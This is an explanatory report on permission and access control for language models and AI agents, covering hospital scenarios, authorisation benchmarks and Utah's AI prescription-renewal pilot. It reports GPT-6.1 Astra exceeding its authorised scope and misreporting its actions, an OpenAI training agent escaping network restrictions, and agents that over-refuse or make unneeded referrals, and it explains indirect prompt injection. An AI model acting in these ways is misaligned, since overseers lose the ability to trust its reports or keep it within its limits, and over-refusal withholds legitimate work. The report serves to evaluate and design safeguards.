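Two metrics measure the advantage. The Utility Gap Index is the average size of the gap in answer quality across all pairs of non-overlapping domains. The Domain Distinguishability Index uses membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's predictions whether it was trained on a given text. With one domain's adapter switched on, the attack tries to separate that domain's training records from another's. On the main version of this index, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

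The table shows the gap in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B when users had access to two domains.

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Union did best because adapters trained separately interfere with each other. But it needs a separate adapter for each combination of domains that some user has, and ten domains allow 1,023 combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer, but acknowledge their methods don't scale well beyond a handful of domains.

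A small gap in answer quality doesn't necessarily mean that the access control has failed. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the gap was close to zero even with one domain per user, because the researchers had divided similar records into artificial domains. The membership attacks still scored between 0.77 and 1.00 for Llama, so the adapters were distinct. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore prefer the Domain Distinguishability Index.

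The Utility Gap Index also has the flaw of ignoring which user did better, so an auditor should check the direction of the gap as well as its size. If a programming error swapped the billing clerk's and laboratory worker's adapters, the clerk would score 70% and the worker 20%. The gap would still be 0.5, and the system would pass.

### Filtering documents before retrieval

An organisation can also leave its private records out of the weights and retrieve them when needed. The system looks up the user's permissions, searches only the documents the user may read, and passes the best matches to the model. An appendix to *Permissioned LLMs* extends the definition of a relevant response to this case by basing it on the documents retrieved instead of the weights used.

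When the system removes forbidden documents before selecting the best ones, the model can't reveal a forbidden document because it never receives it. If the system instead picked the best five documents from the whole collection and then removed three forbidden ones, the user would get only two, even if other permitted documents were useful. If it checked only the finished answer, the model would already have received the forbidden text and might have paraphrased it.

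This filter is an external rule that needs no training, so an administrator can update a nurse's permissions as soon as she changes wards. But it depends on each document having the right permissions, and it can't remove anything the model learned in training. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, warn that fine-tuning on internal data can leak it to unauthorised users, and that adding retrieval makes the risk worse. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on patients' notes would still risk leaking them after adding a filter.

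A system like MMed-RAG would need such a filter too, because it retrieves other patients' reports. A radiologist may be allowed to read them, but the patient isn't.

Software outside the model may also be better at deciding whether to answer. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compares classifiers that check whether a user's role permits an answer with models trained to answer or refuse directly. The models trained to refuse were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate and wrongly refused more often.

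### A doctor, a receptionist and a patient

In a hypothetical hospital, Maria has an appointment on Tuesday to discuss an HIV test. Her doctor may read her full record. The receptionist may see the times of appointments but not the reasons for them. Maria may read only her own record. The receptionist asks the assistant why Maria is coming in.

For the first three designs, suppose the hospital has trained the model or its adapters on patients' notes. With the filter, the notes are only in the searchable collection.

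| Design | What goes wrong | What the receptionist could learn |
|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | A doctor shares the key | Anything the model remembers from any patient's notes, until the hospital retrains it |
| sudoLLM | The receptionist uses a doctor's login | The same, until the hospital closes the account |
| Permissioned LLMs | The software links her account to the clinical adapter | Anything that adapter remembers about any patient |
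| Filter before retrieval | Someone files Maria's test result with the appointments | That test result |

SudoLM and sudoLLM can also fail without a stolen credential, if the model answers a question it should refuse. The filter can fail more widely than the table shows. If the receptionist's account wrongly had a doctor's permissions, she could retrieve every record the doctor can open.

A filter only has to match Maria's patient number to give her access to her own records. This is harder for designs that store records in the model's weights. SudoLM and sudoLLM have only two levels of access, so giving Maria the doctor's level would also let her see other patients' notes. Permissioned LLMs would need a separate adapter for every patient.

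The receptionist may also need part of a record, such as the appointment time but not the diagnosis. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes adapters for different levels of disclosure, so that a user without the right token gets, instead of a refusal, an answer with personal details removed.

But a filter on records wouldn't help if Maria asked for the maximum dose of a sedative, which the model probably knows from its original training. Learned refusals or a separate check on the answer would suit that question better. The hospital could keep patient records out of training, filter them before retrieval, and use a method like sudoLLM only for general medical knowledge. The doctor's access to the dose wouldn't by itself give the assistant permission to order the drug.

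### How AI companies vary access

Anthropic now sells different levels of access to one model. *Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here* (Birchler, 2026) quotes the company confirming that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model and differ only in their safeguards. According to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*, paying subscribers can use Fable, while Mythos is for scientists and cybersecurity researchers in a trusted access programme.

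The company had divided the previous version in the same way in June 2026. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that separate classifiers checked Fable 5's prompts for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When a classifier flagged a prompt, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would flag some harmless prompts.

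This approach avoids the cost of training a separate model for each group, which was one of Liu and colleagues' objections to simpler designs. It also needs no secret key in the weights, because the company can change the safeguards around the model for each account.

OpenAI also plans different levels of access. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it would expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

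### Images

The experiments on SudoLM, sudoLLM and Permissioned LLMs used only text. *AC-LoRA* presents a related system that chooses adapters based on the user's permissions and each adapter's similarity to the question. The paper describes the system as multimodal and says the design can be applied directly to other kinds of input.

Images would create new problems for sudoLLM in particular, because it marks the user's role by rewriting the text. If a patient photographed a handwritten question, the words in the photograph would reach the model unmarked. Any typed message sent with the photograph would still have the lay wording, but the model might not apply that signal to the question in the picture.

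Filters would also need to change. A scan can have another patient's name printed in the corner, and a photograph of a ward whiteboard can show a dozen names. A permission attached to the whole file can't hide part of the image, so the hospital would have to remove those names before the model received the image.

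## Authority to act: agents, prescriptions and permission

A doctor can ignore a wrong dose in a written answer. But if the assistant has already sent the order to a pharmacy, someone has to notice the mistake and cancel the order before the patient takes the drug.

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending emails, paying invoices or changing records. It can often do more than the person using it is allowed to do. A hospital's agent might be able to open every patient's file and place any order, while the receptionist using it is allowed to do neither. The agent, or software around it, therefore has to determine whether the user is authorized to request each action.

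### The same request with and without permission

*SudoBench*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tests this with 135 pairs of scenarios in an invented consulting firm. An access control list sets out the permissions. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same prompt, but the authorisation differs, so the agent should carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. There are three types of pair:

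- User authorisation: the person asking may or may not have the right to the action. An agent that acts for someone without that right is a "confused deputy", because it lends its own powers to a person who lacks them.
- Environment authorisation: the instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email, and a label identifies the source. Attackers can plant instructions in such material, a technique known as indirect prompt injection.
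- Both: the agent has to consider the user's permissions and the source of the instruction together.

In an invented pair of the first type, both scenarios contain the message "Send the Harlow contract to the client's new lawyer." In one, it comes from Priya, who is listed as having permission to share Harlow documents. In the other, it comes from Tom, who works on a different project and doesn't have that permission. The table shows how four kinds of agent would perform.

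| Agent | Priya's request | Tom's request | Correct decisions | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | Right | Wrong | 50% | Never |
| Always refuses | Wrong | Right | 50% | Never |
| Acts at random, half the time | Right half the time | Right half the time | 50% | 25% of the time |
| Checks the list | Right | Right | 100% | Always |

SudoBench counts a pair of scenarios as a pass only if the agent gets both right, so an agent that always refuses scores zero, as does one that obeys everyone. In a test made up mostly of forbidden requests, the agent that always refuses would look very safe.

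*SudoBench* tested ten leading models, some with open weights and some without. When they received no information about authorisation, none passed more than 16% of the scenario pairs. These scores are weak evidence about the models' judgement, because a model that can't see what differs between two scenarios acts with the same probability p in both. Its chance of getting both right is p × (1 − p), which is never more than 25% and is 16% for a model that acts 80% of the time. The low scores are better evidence against the software that runs the agents since, according to *SudoBench*, current systems such as OpenClaw don't give the model information about which users and sources have authorisation.

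When the models did receive this information, the pass rate rose as high as 67–73%. Even at 73%, a model fails about 36 of the 135 pairs. A failed pair contains at least one wrong decision, which could be a forbidden action or a refusal of legitimate work. A company would want to know which, since a forbidden payment usually costs more than a delayed one.

### Checking that the permission made the difference

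An agent might also pass a pair for the wrong reason, for example because the unauthorised request has a more suspicious tone. *DeputyBench* (2026) has pairs whose wording can differ, so it adds a separate study of 28 tasks with tighter controls. The study changes the tasks in three ways, much like the X-ray swaps described earlier:

- It changes only the authorisation fact in the company's records, and whatever must change with it. The agent's decision should change too.
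- It rewrites names, identifiers and the order of the records but leaves the permission alone. The decision should stay the same.
- It hides the evidence about permission but leaves the tools working. The agent can't tell which case it is in, so a careful one would stop and ask.

Each task runs in a small simulated company with its own mail, finance and customer systems. The researchers leave out one of the software checks that would normally block the forbidden action, so they can see whether the model would take it.

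An agent can also avoid unauthorised actions by asking about everything. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on email, calendars and support tickets. It scores whether the agent reached the goal separately from whether it changed anything without permission. It also measures unnecessary questions. People don't always agree on when a question is necessary. Of 13 tasks that the benchmark treats as ambiguous, there were only 10 where its human annotators agreed that the agent needed to ask.

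### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model acted beyond its authorisation. OpenAI had planned to release it in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, during OpenAI's own testing, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

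Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance the two. An agent that has learned to push through obstacles may treat a missing permission as another one. OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the decline as it continues to refine the model.

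According to press reports, these failures happen "in some tests" or "occasionally", which is too vague to compare with a benchmark score. The misreporting may be the more serious finding for anyone who relies on the agent's account of its work, because an unauthorised action is much harder to undo when the agent doesn't mention it.

More capable models don't seem to keep to limits more reliably. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already released, more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

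### Permission checks that the model can't change

A developer can instead have ordinary software decide whether each action may go ahead, as the hospital ordering system described at the start does. The software applies the same check regardless of what any message says.

Many systems check only which tools the agent may use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three widely used toolkits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). By default, all three limit the available tools, but none checks the values in each request before carrying it out and refuses the request if the check can't be completed.

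Limiting a payments agent's tools can determine whether it may issue refunds at all, but can't distinguish a £40 refund to the customer who complained from a £4,000 refund to a stranger. To tell them apart, the software has to check the amount, the recipient and the user behind the request. Developers can add such a check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic proposes one called ScopeGate.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) ties permission to the task. If a user asks an agent to book a hotel for two nights, the system works out which operations this requires. If the agent requests any other operation, a dialog opens and the user decides whether to allow it. The system treats the agent as untrusted, so it handles a stray request the same way whether it comes from an attack or a mistake. The test set has 100 ordinary tasks and 634 requests that deviate from them. The protection depends on users reading the dialogs,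 though, and someone who sees twenty a day will probably start clicking "yes" without reading.

A check can also lack the information it needs. Suppose a consultant lets a ward clerk cancel duplicate scan orders. The clerk asks the agent to cancel one duplicate order and one that isn't a duplicate. Both requests use the same tool on the same kind of record, and only the consultant's instruction shows that the second exceeds the clerk's permission.

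*Same Action, Different Justification* tests pairs of cases in which the final action is identical but only one is authorised. Three language models judged the cases from the tool, target and parameters alone. They scored close to zero when the answer depended on the limits of a delegated permission or on whether anyone could verify the chain of approvals. In the approval-chain cases, they mostly allowed actions they should have blocked. As in SudoBench, a judge can't distinguish two cases if it receives the same information about both. A program given the same three fields would do no better, so the developer has to record who delegated what and pass this to the check.

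External controls can have gaps too. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to work offline but got through a weakness in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

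Utah is trying out an AI agent from the health technology company Doctronic that takes part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The state calls this the first state-approved programme in the US to let an AI system do so legally (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. A renewal works like this:

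1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI reads the name, drug and dose from it.
3. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription data. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
4. The AI asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new medical problems and any laboratory tests that are due.
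5. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

Step 3 should catch many misread photographs. If the AI missed a decimal point, as in the warfarin example, its reading would differ from the stored prescription.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it may renew only drugs on an agreed list. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the number of drugs on the list at 190. The list includes amlodipine for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, fluoxetine for depression, several contraceptives, and apixaban to prevent blood clots.

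Becker's also says that the pilot excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections. But the list includes ibuprofen and celecoxib, so the pilot can't exclude all pain drugs. The list also includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, although the state's website says that the AI won't handle addictive substances. A program that enforced this list perfectly would also enforce any mistakes in it.

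### When a doctor looks

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Becker's describes phase 1 differently, as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The list has at least nine classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 reviews. The difference matters for less common drugs because, under the agreement's version, the pilot could leave phase 1 after doctors had reviewed only a few renewals for glaucoma drops.

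TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctor agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

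| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Unnecessary | 87 |

In phase 1, the doctor can hold back the 65 doubtful renewals. If the AI made the same decisions in phase 3, all 65 would go to the pharmacy, and doctors would later review about three to six of them. Many of the 65 would be harmless, since a missing test result doesn't mean the drug is wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated the disagreements in the first months as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk".

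The agreement rate has two weaknesses. The doctors work with Doctronic, and they judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a symptom, the doctors might not have known to ask either. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also notes the small sample and reports that the state has begun an independent review.

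After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out rare ones. Even if none of the 250 patients in phase 1 had a serious error, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the state considers harm to typical users unlikely.

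Doctronic's application cited stronger figures from its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. The diagnoses matched in only 81%, so the standard for matching plans may have been loose. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions. The state said it had only anecdotes about benefits so far, such as patients getting help at night or in their own language.

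### Who is responsible

Under the agreement, Doctronic is fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system. Harmed patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have against the company, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state offices involved. Becker's reports that the company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor.

Each renewal still carries a doctor's name, though the doctor may never have seen the case. The state's licensing division has agreed not to take action against these doctors merely for being the named prescriber, as long as they rely on the AI and have no direct contact with the patient. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher quoted by TechTarget, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error by the AI injures someone. Even with the right to sue, it is unclear what a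 court would count as negligence by a program.

### Objections and expansion

The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it was in place. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 board members signed a letter about the pilot, which the board wanted suspended. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to TechTarget, the state stressed that doctors were reviewing every recommendation in phase 1. That answers the concern in phase 1 but not in the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot.

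The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

On 5 October Utah announced three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one by August AI, which will also renew existing prescriptions, with checks for drug interactions and suicide risk. Nolla Health's pilot goes further by letting an AI system prescribe certain acne drugs, and Expect Fitness's drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Clinicians will review the AI's decisions closely at first and less closely later. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports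 that third-party evaluators will help oversee the work, which should make the results easier to trust than a company's review of its own system.

### A permitted renewal that is wrong for the patient

In a hypothetical case, a woman takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day for an irregular heartbeat. For this condition, doctors halve the dose for patients who meet two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and a blood test showing poor kidney function. Since her last appointment she has turned 80, and her weight has fallen from 64 to 58 kg. She asks the AI to renew her prescription.

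| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is she who she says she is? | Yes |
| Is the drug on the list? | Yes |
| Is it a controlled substance? | No |
| Does it match her latest prescription? | Yes |
| Is the dose unchanged? | Yes |
| Is the dose still right for her? | No |

The renewal passes every permission check because nothing about the prescription has changed. The old dose is now too high and could make her bleed. The AI isn't allowed to lower it, so it should refer her to a doctor, but first it has to find out her weight. The agreement's list of questions covers recent medical events and due laboratory tests, but not weight.

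Her medical record might contain it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to such records.

A programmer could turn the apixaban rule into a check, using her date of birth and a weight that she types in. Every drug on the list would need its own check, and some warning signs don't fit a rule. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash during a renewal. A clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

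A model's judgement is useful here because it can respond to a remark that no programmer anticipated. It is safest to use that judgement only to add caution. The software would block anything outside the user's permissions or the drug list, and the model could refer a permitted renewal to a doctor but never approve a blocked one. A mistaken referral then takes up some of a doctor's time, as 87 in every 1,000 requests did in Utah. The model can still miss a problem, and then the renewal goes through unless a doctor or pharmacist stops it.
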